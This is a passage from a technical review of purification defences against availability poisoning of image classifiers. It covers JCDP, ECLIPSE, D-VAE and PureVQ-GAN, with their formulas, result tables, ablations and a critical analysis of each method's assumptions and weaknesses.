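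$$\bar x_{t-1}\sim\mathcal{N}\Big(\mu_t-\sigma_t^2\,\nabla_{\bar x_t}\big[\lambda_1 D_m(\bar x_t,\tilde x_t)+\lambda_2 D_p(\bar x_t,\tilde x_t)\big],\ \sigma_t^2 I\Big).$$

$D_m$ is the mean squared difference between the two images' pixels. $D_p$ is a perceptual distance. A second, pretrained network turns each image into a list of features, and $D_p$ measures how far apart the two lists are. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weight of each distance.

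The formula comes from Bayes' rule. JCDP looks for an image that is probable given both the previous denoising step and the poisoned picture. Jiang and colleagues model the second probability as falling exponentially with distance. Over a small step, its logarithm is nearly linear, and multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function shifts the mean by $\sigma_t^2$ times the slope and leaves the variance unchanged.

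The whole procedure for one image is:

1. Add noise to the poisoned image up to the chosen small depth.
2. Let the diffusion model compute the mean for the next step.
3. Compute the two distances to the noised poisoned image and shift the mean in the direction that reduces them.
4. Draw the next image from the Gaussian around the shifted mean, and repeat from step 2 until no noise is left.
5. Repeat the whole pass a fixed number of times.

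Jiang and colleagues justify pulling the purifier's output towards the poisoned image by arguing that the perturbation is tiny, so an image close to the poisoned one is also close to the clean one. But a classifier can learn a shortcut from a very faint remnant of the perturbation. The pixel pull is proportional to the difference between the output and the poisoned image, so it restores the same share of the removed poison as of the lost detail. Guidance therefore helps only if the recovered detail helps the classifier more than the recovered poison harms it. That is probably not the case when the poison is an extreme change to a single pixel, which would explain why JCDP fails against OPS.

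### What JCDP restores

The table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images before and after purification of its training set. Jiang and colleagues used 26,032 clean images for the SVHN house numbers.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 (clean ceiling 95.3%) | CIFAR-100 (clean ceiling 78.8%) | SVHN (clean ceiling 96.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 21.2 → 93.1 | 14.8 → 70.9 | 13.9 → 94.7 |
| EM, one pattern per class | 20.7 → 94.0 | 4.0 → 67.8 | – |
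| REM | 20.5 → 92.2 | 10.9 → 65.3 | 11.6 → 89.9 |
| LSP | 15.0 → 92.4 | 4.1 → 68.7 | 7.3 → 93.3 |
| TAP | 7.8 → 90.8 | 8.6 → 68.0 | 41.0 → 94.9 |

On CIFAR-10, the restored accuracy is within 5 points of the ceiling on every attack and within 3 on most. On CIFAR-100, it falls 8 to 13.5 points short, although part of that gap may come from a high ceiling. In a comparison with image compression, Jiang and colleagues list a clean accuracy of 74.5% for CIFAR-100, close to what other groups report for a ResNet-18. Measured against that figure, the shortfall on EM would be under 4 points.

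JCDP's advantage over simple compression depends on the attack and the dataset. Converting CIFAR-10 images to greyscale takes almost no computing and gave 93.0% accuracy against EM and 92.8% against REM, about the same as JCDP. Against LSP, greyscale and JPEG reached only about 83%, roughly nine points below JCDP. On CIFAR-100, JCDP was ahead on all three attacks.

Jiang and colleagues credit guidance with their lead over AVATAR. In their ablation, which removes one component at a time, guidance contributes less than this suggests. The ablation covers only EM.

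| Diffusion model | Guidance | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, 80,000 training steps | no | 90.6 | 69.0 |
| Fine-tuned, 1,000 steps | no | 91.4 | 69.3 |
| Fine-tuned, 10,000 steps | no | 91.9 | 69.7 |
| Fine-tuned, 10,000 steps | yes | 93.1 | 70.9 |

Guidance adds 1.2 points on each dataset. Fine-tuning needs far less training, with 1,000 steps beating 80,000 steps from scratch, and it adds about another point on CIFAR-10. The most informative result is in the first row, where an unguided model trained from scratch on 10,000 clean images restored 90.6% accuracy. AVATAR restored 90.95% with a model trained on all 50,000 originals. So against EM, a fifth as many clean images worked almost as well, even without JCDP's improvements.

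JCDP's largest reported advantage over AVATAR is on LSP, where it reaches 92.4% accuracy to AVATAR's 85.7%, and no ablation explains it. Some of the gap comes from how the two were compared. Jiang and colleagues copied AVATAR's published figures instead of running it on their own poisoned images. The two versions of LSP seem to have differed, because an undefended classifier scored 15.0% on one and 10.8% on the other. When Wang, Lu and colleagues ran both purifiers on the same LSP images, JCDP reached 91.22% and AVATAR 89.05%.

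### Training without labels

Purification produces an ordinary set of images, so they should also work for training methods other than classification. Jiang and colleagues tested this with contrastive learning, which trains a network, without labels, to produce similar descriptions of two altered versions of the same image and different descriptions of different images. Researchers then fit a simple linear classifier to the descriptions to see how much the network has learned.

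Contrastive poisoning, which targets contrastive learning, does less damage than the attacks on classifiers. On CIFAR-10 it lowered the accuracy of SimCLR, a contrastive method, from 90.4% to 44.9%. JCDP raised it to 86.6%, compared with 79.3% for a contrastive form of adversarial training. With JCDP, two other training methods, MoCo v2 and BYOL, reached 86.0% and 85.7%; their accuracy without poisoning was 89.3% and 92.2%. On CIFAR-100 all three reached about 57%, six to eight points below their accuracy without poisoning.

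JCDP also worked against UC, the cluster-based attack. On Pets, a small set of cat and dog photographs, SimCLR's accuracy fell from 48.3% to 17.9% under one version of the attack and 26.1% under the other. JCDP restored it almost fully, to 46.0% and 47.5%. The clean accuracy was low, however, which leaves little room for differences to show.

### The purifier has seen the test images

JCDP's 10,000 clean images are the CIFAR-10 test set without its labels. Jiang and colleagues chose them because they come from the same source as the training images and don't overlap with them. But they also measure the classifier's accuracy on this test set, so the purifier has already used the images on which it is evaluated.

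The purifier never sees the labels, so this isn't the same as training a classifier on the test set, but information could still leak through the images. Fine-tuning for 10,000 steps with 256 images per step passes over the 10,000 test images 256 times, which is enough for a diffusion model to memorize some of them. If the model then rebuilt a poisoned image of a horse to look more like a particular test horse, the classifier would train on part of that test image with the correct label.

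The small noising depth limits how much the overlap with test images can help, because the output has to stay close to the input. Jiang and colleagues also trained the diffusion model on CIFAR-100 instead, so it had seen no CIFAR-10 test images. This model restored accuracy to 92.1% on EM and 89.1% on LSP, compared with 93.1% and 92.4% for the original. The overlap can therefore have contributed at most about one point on EM and three on LSP, and probably less, since the CIFAR-100 model was also trained on different subjects and had no fine-tuning.

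So the weakness doesn't overturn the result, but it makes the main table slightly too favourable. It was also avoidable. In their tests of BridgePure, Wang, Lu and colleagues protected 40,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, drew their clean examples from the remaining 10,000, and used the test set only for testing.

### Learning from different pictures

Jiang and colleagues ran the CIFAR-100 experiment mainly to find out how similar the clean images must be to the poisoned ones. They tested three levels of similarity, always without fine-tuning and with the same number of clean images as before. The table gives the restored accuracy.

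| Poisoned images | Clean images for the diffusion model | EM | LSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 92.1 | 89.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 66.9 | 66.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 89.3 | 85.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 52.9 | 54.1 |

The surprising results are in the SVHN rows, where a diffusion model trained only on house numbers cleaned photographs of horses and ships well enough to give 89.3% accuracy against EM. The cleaned images were blurrier than the originals but still recognisable. Jiang and colleagues suspect that guidance is responsible, because it pulls each image back towards the one it came from, but they leave the question open.

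The shallow depth is another likely cause. At low noise, a denoiser can rely on general patterns, such as neighbouring pixels having similar colours and edges continuing, which it can learn from photographs of house numbers as well as from photographs of horses. This also fits the failure on CIFAR-100, where the classifier must tell apart 100 classes and depends more on fine detail. The SVHN model restored accuracy there to 52.9% and 54.1%, about what JPEG compression achieves on the same two attacks (56.0% and 53.5%), so with clean images this different, JCDP does little more than a general-purpose smoothing filter would.

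Switching to a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-100 lowered AVATAR's accuracy by about 3 points on EM and 6 on LSP, compared with 1 and 3 for JCDP, although AVATAR's model was trained on five times as many CIFAR-100 images. This is some evidence that guidance or repeated passes matter more when the clean images don't match the poisoned dataset, but Jiang and colleagues didn't repeat the mismatch test without guidance or repeated passes.

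### ECLIPSE: 2,000 images and no pretrained model

Wang, Hu and colleagues make the same objection to JCDP, which needs a pretrained diffusion model and 10,000 clean images, equal to a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set. They consider both requirements unrealistic for a victim of sabotage. They instead assume that the victim has a private clean set equal to 4% of the training set for CIFAR-10 and 1.5% for ImageNet, and trains a diffusion model on it from scratch.

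ECLIPSE has three stages. The first trains the diffusion model for 250,000 steps on the clean images, each of which appears five times in the training data. The second adds 100 steps of noise to every poisoned image and denoises it in one unguided pass, as AVATAR does. The third degrades the denoised images to produce the final training set. It turns each one grey with a probability of 40% and adds light Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.05, to all of them.

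The third stage is needed because no single depth suits both smooth and fine-grained perturbations. Wang, Hu and colleagues therefore pick a moderate depth that suits fine-grained poisons and treat the rest separately. Smooth poisons such as EM and LSP alter mainly the colours, which greyscale removes. The light noise is mostly for SEP. After denoising, the remaining SEP perturbations looked much like the outlines of the objects in the pictures. A network could easily learn them, but they were weak enough for a little noise to break up.

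### Copies of the clean images

The usual remedy for having only 2,000 images is augmentation, which enlarges the set with cropped, flipped, rotated or blended versions of the same pictures. Wang, Hu and colleagues tried this, but the resulting purifier failed against some attacks, particularly SEP. Plain copies of the images worked better. Their explanation is that a diffusion model learns to produce whatever it trains on, including rotated and blended pictures, whereas copies leave the distribution of images unchanged.

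This is a good reason to avoid augmentation but not to make copies. ECLIPSE's training procedure draws images at random from the enlarged set for a fixed number of steps. If every picture appears five times, each picture is still as likely to be drawn as before, so training with copies is the same procedure as training without them. Copies also contain no new information, although Wang, Hu and colleagues suggest that the larger volume might help the model learn the distribution.

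Restored accuracy nevertheless rose from 78.30% with no copies to 82.80% with four on EM, and from 77.97% to 82.85% on SEP, while the average over eight attacks rose only from 82.70% to 83.82%. Variation between training runs could explain this, as could some detail of how the program steps through the data. Either way, it seems that ECLIPSE's results can differ by several points without any real difference in method.

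### What ECLIPSE restores, and which stage does it

The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each combination of the three treatments. Training on clean data gives 94.95%. The average also includes two attacks that have no column in the table. URP gives all images in a class the same random noise. EFP, which was designed to withstand adversarial training, had little effect, as an undefended classifier still scored 86.64% against it.

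| Treatment | EM | REM | LSP | SEP | TAP | AR | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.58 | 27.34 | 24.48 | 9.01 | 26.16 | 10.59 | 27.33 |
| Diffusion only | 27.45 | 35.74 | 39.93 | 44.97 | 86.63 | 83.98 | 60.18 |
| Greyscale only | 78.69 | 67.05 | 68.19 | 7.53 | 30.95 | 37.63 | 54.36 |
| Noise only | 20.43 | 28.83 | 27.11 | 11.93 | 84.90 | 33.14 | 46.87 |
| Greyscale and noise | 78.82 | 75.51 | 80.08 | 14.66 | 83.32 | 60.96 | 70.48 |
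| Diffusion and greyscale | 73.22 | 67.48 | 81.58 | 41.30 | 86.31 | 84.22 | 74.66 |
| Diffusion and noise | 61.30 | 77.33 | 68.70 | 84.07 | 86.94 | 87.59 | 78.77 |
| All three | 82.80 | 82.72 | 84.58 | 82.85 | 86.13 | 87.32 | 83.82 |

The full method restores accuracy to between 82% and 88% on these six attacks. Its lowest accuracy overall is 77.20%, on EFP, where purification lowered accuracy by more than nine points because the attack had barely reduced it. On a set of nine attacks, ECLIPSE averaged 83.69%, compared with 79.48% for JPEG compression and 75.63% for adversarial training.

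Greyscale and noise together, without any diffusion model, bring a classifier to about 80% accuracy on EM and LSP and 83% on TAP. Adding diffusion raises these figures by only three to four and a half points, but it raises accuracy from 14.66% to 82.85% on SEP and from 60.96% to 87.32% on AR. Someone who knew that the attack was EM or LSP could therefore skip the diffusion model and lose little accuracy.

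The second row is also relevant to the claim that noise absorbs any bounded poison, because at a depth of 100 steps a denoiser trained on 2,000 images left a classifier at 27.45% accuracy on EM. Wang, Hu and colleagues label this row AVATAR in their comparison with earlier defences, where the figures for AVATAR are identical to those in the diffusion-only row. Their table therefore shows how AVATAR's routine performs with a diffusion model trained on 2,000 images. It is not evidence against AVATAR with the public ImageNet model, which restored about 90% accuracy on EM. A defender with access to such a model would do better to use it.

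The reason the small model fails on EM is less certain. JCDP's plain model, trained from scratch on 10,000 images, restored 90.6% accuracy on EM, so the small model may have had too few clean images. A difference in the amount of noise may also contribute. Wang, Hu and colleagues train with a cosine schedule, and if their 100 steps belong to that schedule, they add at most about half as much noise as AVATAR.

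More clean images didn't consistently help ECLIPSE. With 2%, 4%, 6% and 8% of the training set's size, average accuracy was 81.86%, 83.82%, 83.20% and 80.75%. The decline at the end comes mostly from SEP, where accuracy dropped from 82.85% to 65.51%, and to a lesser extent from EM and REM, while accuracy on URP kept rising. A better-trained model reproduces fine detail more faithfully, possibly including the remnants of SEP that resemble object outlines. The number of diffusion steps involves a similar trade-off. At 50 steps, accuracy on SEP fell to 55.07%, and at 150 steps it reached 83.99% but accuracy on most other attacks fell.

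ECLIPSE's standard settings for depth, copies and number of clean images are the ones that scored best in these comparisons. The scores were measured on clean test images against known attacks. A real victim has no clean test images and doesn't know the attack, so the reported average is a little optimistic. The effect is modest, since neighbouring settings averaged between 79.77% and 83.60%.

A user with a few clean images could instead label them and add them to the poisoned set. Wang, Lu and colleagues did this with 4,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, and a classifier trained on the mixture reached 77.9% accuracy on EM, 80.1% on LSP, 79.6% on AR and 84.9% on TAP. ECLIPSE scored about 1 to 8 points higher on all four with half as many clean images and no labels for them. The results come from two papers with different training recipes, but ECLIPSE's advantage is probably real for AR and small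 or doubtful for TAP.

### An attack designed against ECLIPSE

Wang, Hu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the defence. The attacker builds a classifier from the diffusion model's network design by replacing the last layer, then computes error-minimising noise against it, taking the greyscale and noise stage into account. ECLIPSE restored accuracy to 82.62% against this attack, about its usual level.

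The test is weaker than it sounds, because the attacker copies the diffusion model's architecture but never passes an image through the purifier's noising and denoising, so the perturbation isn't optimised to survive them. Adversarial training, which the attack wasn't designed to defeat, did just as well at 82.76%. How well ECLIPSE resists an attacker who optimises through the full purification is still unknown. Wang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the method copes poorly with convolution-based attacks such as CUDA.

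### ECLIPSE on ImageNet

On ImageNet the advantage over simple compression nearly disappears. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18, including when each treatment is applied to unpoisoned images.

| Treatment | TAP | URP | AR | Unpoisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 51.3 | 25.7 | 72.1 |
| Diffusion only | 52.3 | 65.3 | 54.0 | 72.3 |
| JPEG compression | 61.2 | 60.8 | 59.4 | 66.2 |
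| ECLIPSE | 61.9 | 60.4 | 58.9 | 67.0 |

ECLIPSE and JPEG are within a point of each other in every column, a smaller gap than the variation in ECLIPSE's own copying experiment. With DenseNet-121, a deeper classifier, JPEG did better on TAP and AR, while ECLIPSE did better on URP and clean images. The diffusion stage alone barely reduced accuracy on clean images and was the best treatment for URP, so on large images the greyscale and noise steps remove about five points of accuracy that the denoiser had preserved.

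Wang, Hu and colleagues ran only these three attacks on ImageNet. They classify all three as fine-grained poisons, the kind their diffusion stage handles best on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet results don't include EM, REM and LSP, which that stage barely affected on small images.

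## Purifying without clean images: variational autoencoders

ECLIPSE needs only 2,000 clean images, but someone whose data has been poisoned may have none. They would then have to train the purifier on the poisoned images, and an ordinary generative model learns the poison along with the images. This happened when Dolatabadi and colleagues trained AVATAR's diffusion model on TAP images. D-VAE, by Yu, Wang and colleagues, also trains only on the poisoned set, but it limits how much information the model can store about each image, in the hope of leaving out the poison.

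On CIFAR-10, D-VAE restored accuracy to an average of 90.0% across eight attacks, compared with 94.57% for training on clean data. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) lists reliance on auxiliary data as a general weakness of generative purifiers, and D-VAE is the main exception.

### A limit on what the code can carry

In a variational autoencoder (VAE), an encoder network turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers, called the code, and a decoder network rebuilds the image from the code. For each number $z_j$ in the code, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$, and the VAE draws $z_j$ at random from the Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation. The randomness hides small differences between codes, so the decoder can use only the larger ones.

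The training loss charges the encoder for every code that differs from pure noise. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the code's Gaussians and standard normal ones:

$$K(x)=\tfrac12\sum_j\big(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-\ln\sigma_j^2-1\big).$$

A number with mean 0 and spread 1 adds nothing to $K$ and gives the decoder no information about the image. A number with mean 1 and spread 0.5 adds about 0.82 nats (a nat is a unit of information equal to 1.44 bits). Averaged over all images, $K$ is an upper limit on the information that the code contains about an image.

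Yu, Wang and colleagues train the VAE to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}}=\sum_{x}\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\,\max\big(K(x),K_{\text{target}}\big),$$

where $\hat x$ is the rebuilt image and $\lambda$ is a weight. Once the charge falls to $K_{\text{target}}$, reducing it further brings no benefit, so the target sets the information limit. Their targets are between 1 and 4.5. Three nats would be enough to tell apart only about twenty pictures, so the target presumably applies to each small part of the code rather than to the whole image.

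One experiment tested how the limit affects poison by training VAEs with different limits on CIFAR-10 images poisoned with EM, REM and LSP, then training a ResNet-18 on each set of rebuilt images. As the limit tightened, the rebuilt images became less faithful. Accuracy on clean test images rose at first because the VAE removed more of the poison, then fell because it also removed the objects. Diffusion purifiers show the same trade-off as the noising depth increases.

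The VAE restored more accuracy than JPEG compression at the same image quality, which Yu, Wang and colleagues measured by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) between the poisoned image and the processed one. At a PSNR of 28 decibels, the complete D-VAE method restored accuracy to an average of 90.0% over eight attacks, while JPEG at quality 70 reached 56.4%. JPEG removes much of the poison only at settings that badly damage the picture. At quality 10, it reached 82.6%, but the PSNR fell to 22 decibels.

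They also tried plain autoencoders, which have no random sampling or KL penalty, and restricted them by making the layers narrower. At equal PSNR, the VAE removed more of the REM and LSP poison, but the two did about equally well on EM, so any bottleneck seems to be enough for EM.

### Why a strong shortcut might not fit

Yu, Wang and colleagues explain the result with a model of two equally common classes. Each image has two Gaussian features, one that describes the object and one unrelated to the class. The attacker changes the unrelated feature so that its average differs between the classes.

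The best classifier for such data weights each feature by the distance between its class averages divided by its variance within a class. If the object feature has class averages 2 apart and a standard deviation of 1 within each class, its weight is 2. If the attacker's feature has averages only 0.2 apart but a standard deviation of 0.05, its weight is 0.2/0.0025, or 80. On clean test images, the attacker's feature varies independently of the class. A chance deviation of 0.1 moves the classifier's score by 8, while the object typically moves it by 2, so the classifier is often wrong. Perturbations therefore do the most damage when they separate the classes well and vary little within each class.

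The next step is to show that such features fit badly into a VAE's code. Let $r$ be half the distance between the class averages divided by the spread within a class. Shift and rescale the feature so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 overall, and call its distribution $p_z$. Theorem 3.3 in the D-VAE paper bounds how far $p_z$ is from a standard normal distribution:

$$\tfrac12\ln(1+r^2)-\ln 2\ \le\ D_{KL}\big(p_z\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,1)\big)\ \le\ \tfrac12\ln(1+r^2).$$

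The upper bound is about 0.35 nats for $r=1$ and about 2.3 nats for $r=10$. The exact divergence equals the upper bound minus the information the feature gives about the class. That information is at most $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats. With $r=1$ the two classes overlap so much that they almost form a single bell curve, and the divergence is about 0.01 nats. With $r=10$ they form two separate peaks, and the divergence is about 1.6 nats.

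Yu, Wang and colleagues conclude that a VAE with a limit between these values could pass the weak feature through unchanged but would have to push the strong one's distribution towards a single bell curve. The classes would then be closer together relative to their spread, making the feature a poorer shortcut.

### What the two-class model leaves out

The theorem considers only shifting and rescaling, but an encoder is a neural network that can also change the shape of a feature's distribution. Any single feature with a continuous distribution can be transformed into a normally distributed one without losing information. If the distribution has two separate peaks, one for each class, the encoder could map one class to the positive half of the bell curve and the other to the negative half. The mismatch would then be zero, and the classes would still be perfectly separated.

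The theorem also concerns only one part of the VAE's penalty $K$, the mismatch between the overall distribution of codes and a normal distribution. Averaged over the images, $K$ is the sum of this mismatch and the information in the code. A strong shortcut needs little information, because the decoder can redraw most of the pattern once the code identifies the class, and one bit is enough to tell two classes apart.

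A simpler explanation comes from the first term of the loss, which trains the VAE to keep the squared error low. A perturbation that changes every colour value by 8 on the 0–255 scale adds only as much error as there is in an image with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels. Because the code can hold only limited information, the VAE reduces the error more by recording the larger features of the picture than by recording the perturbation. This explanation doesn't depend on how well the perturbation predicts the class. It suggests that perturbations will survive if they are large in a few places or resemble the smooth variation that the code has to record anyway.

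The model also fits poorly when an attack doesn't form two tidy clusters. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, measured how easily a linear classifier can separate the classes in poisoned data. AR and the adversarial poisons, the family that includes TAP, were about as hard to separate as clean images. Both still ruin deep networks, so a strong shortcut needn't be a simple gap between two averages. In the deeper layers of a network, however, images of the same class do crowd together under all the attacks that Zhu and colleagues examined, which partly supports the claim about small spread.

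They used this finding to design a new attack, MI-UE, which pulls the features of each class as close together as possible. D-VAE restored accuracy to 84.86% against MI-UE, the lowest of the eight attacks in their comparison, although accuracy against REM was only 1.5 points higher. This suggests that a small spread does not make a perturbation easy for a VAE to suppress, but the test is indirect, because MI-UE tightens the features of a ResNet-18 and not those of the VAE's encoder.

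*Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) presents a stronger counterexample, FUSE, which spreads its perturbation across coarse and fine patterns. A ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned data reaches only 9.41% accuracy without any defence, so FUSE is a very strong shortcut, yet purification with D-VAE raises accuracy only to 12.23%. The paper's D-VAE figures for the four older attacks equal those that Yu, Wang and colleagues published, so they don't independently confirm that the new run of D-VAE was set up well. If the result holds, a VAE won't necessarily remove a shortcut just because it is strong.

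### A second decoder for the perturbation

A tight limit removes the poison from the rebuilt image but also blurs the image. The difference $x-\hat x$ then contains both the poison and the lost detail. A purifier that could separate the two could subtract only the poison from the original image and keep the detail.

D-VAE attempts this with a second decoder, which produces an estimate $\hat p$ of the perturbation. Its input is the code $z$ plus a list of numbers $u_y$ that belongs to the image's class $y$. D-VAE learns one such list, or class embedding, for every class. The complete network minimises

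$$\sum_{x,y}\ \|x-\hat x\|^2+\|(x-\hat x)-\hat p\|^2+\lambda\max\big(K(x),K_{\text{target}}\big).$$

The first term trains the first decoder to rebuild the image. The middle term trains the second decoder to predict what the first one missed. It equals $\|x-(\hat x+\hat p)\|^2$, so the two decoders' outputs should add up to the poisoned image. The last term is the information limit again. The loss doesn't use the true perturbation, which the user doesn't know.

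The second decoder could in principle reproduce lost detail instead of poison, but its two inputs, the code and the class embedding, contain little of that detail. For example, a tight code leaves out the exact position of a horse's leg, and the class embedding can't supply it because the position varies between pictures of horses. The class embedding can store a pattern that recurs throughout a class. The decoder also takes the code because most attacks vary their noise from image to image.

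Here Yu, Wang and colleagues rely on strong shortcuts being easy to reproduce once the class is known. They show that a Gaussian feature with little spread within a class then has low entropy, so a short description is enough to reproduce it. Earlier they argued that the same features are hard to fit through the code. Both claims can hold, because the second decoder gets the class from the label, not the code. But the first decoder could also work out the class from the code, and it would then need little extra information to reproduce the poison too.

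### Two stages

A tight limit finds the perturbation but spoils the picture, and a loose limit does the reverse. D-VAE therefore uses one after the other.

1. In stage one, train D-VAE on the poisoned images with a tight limit, then subtract its estimate $\hat p$ from each poisoned image.
2. In stage two, train a new D-VAE from scratch on the corrected images with a looser limit, and subtract its estimate too.
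3. Pass the twice-corrected images through the D-VAE from stage two, and keep the first decoder's reconstruction as the purified set.

The user sets both limits by how closely each reconstruction matches its input, which requires no clean images. For stage one, Yu, Wang and colleagues aim for a PSNR of 20 to 22 decibels, or a typical error of 20 to 26 on the 0–255 scale. At that quality, most of the perturbation stays in the difference between the input and its reconstruction, where the second decoder can recover it. For stage two they aim for 28 to 30 decibels, an error of 8 to 10. The usual perturbations give a poisoned image a PSNR slightly above 30 decibels against its original, so the stage-two reconstruction differs from its input slightly more than the poisoned image differs from the original.

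On CIFAR-10 this rule gave targets of 1.0 and 3.0, which stayed the same for every attack. CIFAR-100 needed a target of 4.5 in stage two. For the larger ImageNet images, the stage-one target was 1.5 and the encoder shrank each image to an eighth of its width.

The exact targets matter little, as four other pairs, with 0.5 to 1.5 in stage one and 2.5 to 3.5 in stage two, gave average accuracies between 89.1% and 89.6%. Results may differ more between laboratories. When Wang, Lu and colleagues ran D-VAE on their own poisoned images, it restored accuracy to 83.22% against TAP, compared with 90.48% in the original paper.

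Because the rule assumes a perturbation of the usual size, a larger one could defeat it. Yu, Wang and colleagues doubled the L-infinity bound to 16/255 for four attacks and raised LSP's L2 length to 4.0, about four times its normal value, without changing the targets. Average accuracy over the five attacks fell from 90.0% to 87.6%. Accuracy against TAP was unaffected, at 90.55%, and accuracy against LSP fell from 91.20% to 86.43%. An attacker gains little from the larger perturbations, which are also easier to see.

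### Which steps do the work

Yu, Wang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with parts of the procedure removed. The table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images.

| Attack | No purification | Without stage two | Without the final reconstruction | Without stage one | Complete method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTGA | 11.10 | 12.78 | 13.87 | 78.62 | 89.21 |
| EM | 12.26 | 78.96 | 80.77 | 91.85 | 91.42 |
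| TAP | 25.44 | 21.12 | 23.02 | 90.97 | 90.48 |
| REM | 22.43 | 25.44 | 23.84 | 82.06 | 86.38 |
| SEP | 6.63 | 4.83 | 5.29 | 90.76 | 90.74 |
| LSP | 13.14 | 93.47 | 93.58 | 66.76 | 91.20 |
| AR | 12.50 | 11.49 | 14.23 | 91.39 | 91.77 |
| OPS | 22.03 | 41.57 | 66.39 | 51.71 | 88.95 |
| Mean | 15.69 | 36.21 | 40.12 | 80.52 | 90.01 |

Subtraction alone restores accuracy on LSP to 93.47%, about a point below the ceiling. This is better than the complete method, because the final reconstruction loses some image detail. Subtraction also recovers most of the accuracy lost to EM. For NTGA, TAP, REM, SEP and AR, it recovers almost none of the lost accuracy, even when D-VAE subtracts twice.

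The final reconstruction greatly improves accuracy on these five attacks, raising it on SEP, for example, from 5.29% to 90.74%. Stage one changes accuracy by at most half a point on EM, TAP, SEP and AR, so a single D-VAE with a loose limit would have done about as well on those four. It adds about 4 points on REM, 11 on NTGA, 24 on LSP and 37 on OPS.

These results are hard to reconcile with the explanation that a VAE tends to discard perturbations with little spread within a class. OPS has no such spread and LSP has very little, so the VAE's reconstruction should remove them most easily, but without stage one it handles these two attacks worst.

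The explanation based on squared error fits better. Failing to reproduce an altered pixel causes a large error in one place, which the VAE can avoid by storing a little information about that pixel. LSP's coloured blocks resemble the broad areas of colour in ordinary photographs. Diffusion purifiers also have difficulty removing smooth patterns, but D-VAE has an advantage because its subtraction step works best on the patterns that survive reconstruction.

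### The extracted patterns still poison clean images

To check that the second decoder had found the poison, Yu, Wang and colleagues added its estimates for each attack to the clean CIFAR-10 images and trained a new classifier on the result. On clean test images, the classifier scored 9.6% for EM and between 12.9% and 28.6% for AR, LSP, OPS, REM and NTGA. The same classifiers correctly labelled 91.3% of the original EM-poisoned images and at least 99.7% of those poisoned by the other five attacks, so they had evidently learned nearly the same shortcuts that the real attacks contain. The check doesn't include TAP and SEP, whose perturbations D-VAE cannot separate out.

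The result does not show that subtraction cleans the images. For AR, the extracted noise is an effective poison, yet subtracting it leaves a classifier at 11.49% accuracy. The accompanying measurements suggest why. The real AR noise has an L2 length of 0.98, the extracted noise has a length of 0.68, and the two are about 1.3 apart. Two unrelated patterns of those lengths would be about 1.2 apart. The second decoder has apparently learned the kind of texture that AR gives each class but not the particular values in each picture, which is enough to poison a new image but not to repair an old one. For OPS, the lengths are 1.27 and 1.77 and the distance is only 0.84, so much of the extracted pattern coincides with the real one.

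Because the second decoder can imitate an attack, it can also apply one to new images. Yu, Wang and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 images, with EM and trained D-VAE on them. They then ran it on the remaining clean images and added the resulting patterns to them. A classifier trained on the whole set reached 10.09% accuracy. With LSP, OPS and REM in place of EM, accuracy was 15.58%, 20.59% and 29.00%. An image owner could use this method to protect new pictures without the original tool, and a saboteur could use it to copy an attack from a few hundred examples.

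### What the labels are for

D-VAE needs a label for every image, because its second decoder looks up the class embedding by label. Someone training a classifier already has these labels, but using them makes the separation step depend on the attack's patterns following the labels.

The cluster-based attack UC gives similar images the same pattern whatever their class. If a class contains several clusters, its single embedding has to cover several patterns and the code would have to supply the rest, so subtraction would probably remove less. D-VAE should keep some of its effect because the final reconstruction doesn't use labels. That may not hold for every pattern, since the reconstruction struggled with smooth patterns and isolated pixels when the ablation removed stage one.

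Unlabelled images collected for contrastive learning pose a more basic problem, because without labels there is no embedding to look up. Putting every image in one class or assigning labels by clustering would be possible, but neither would reliably match the pattern. Yu, Wang and colleagues tested only attacks on supervised classifiers and leave attacks on unsupervised learning to future work.

The closest evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, who tested D-VAE on TUE, an attack made with a contrastively trained network so that it also works against contrastive learning. Purification restored accuracy to 91.49%, but for an ordinary classifier trained with labels, not for contrastive learning. Wang, Lu and colleagues tested purification against UC and three attacks that work on contrastive learning, but they didn't include D-VAE.

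### A discrete code and a discriminator

PureVQ-GAN (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) is a newer purifier that also trains on the poisoned set. Its encoder reduces a CIFAR-10 image to an 8 by 8 grid and replaces the content of each position with the nearest of 512 learned vectors. The decoder rebuilds the image from these vectors alone. Choosing one of 512 vectors takes 9 bits, so the code holds at most 576 bits per image. During training, a second network, the discriminator, tries to tell the rebuilt images from the training images, which pushes the decoder towards sharp results. Without the discriminator, the rebuilt images were blurry and classifiers did worse.

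Branch and colleagues tested the purifier against a backdoor attack and two forms of targeted poisoning, with 1% of the training images poisoned. Purification cut the backdoor's success rate from 43.95% without a defence to 1.64%, and the classifier kept 94.61% accuracy on clean images. It also reduced the success rates of the two targeted attacks from 44% and 46% to zero.

These are good results for a purifier that needs no separate clean set, but they may not carry over to availability attacks. The discriminator learns what real pictures look like from the 99% of training images that are clean. If the attacker has altered every image, the discriminator will treat the perturbation as part of a real picture and penalise reconstructions that lack it.

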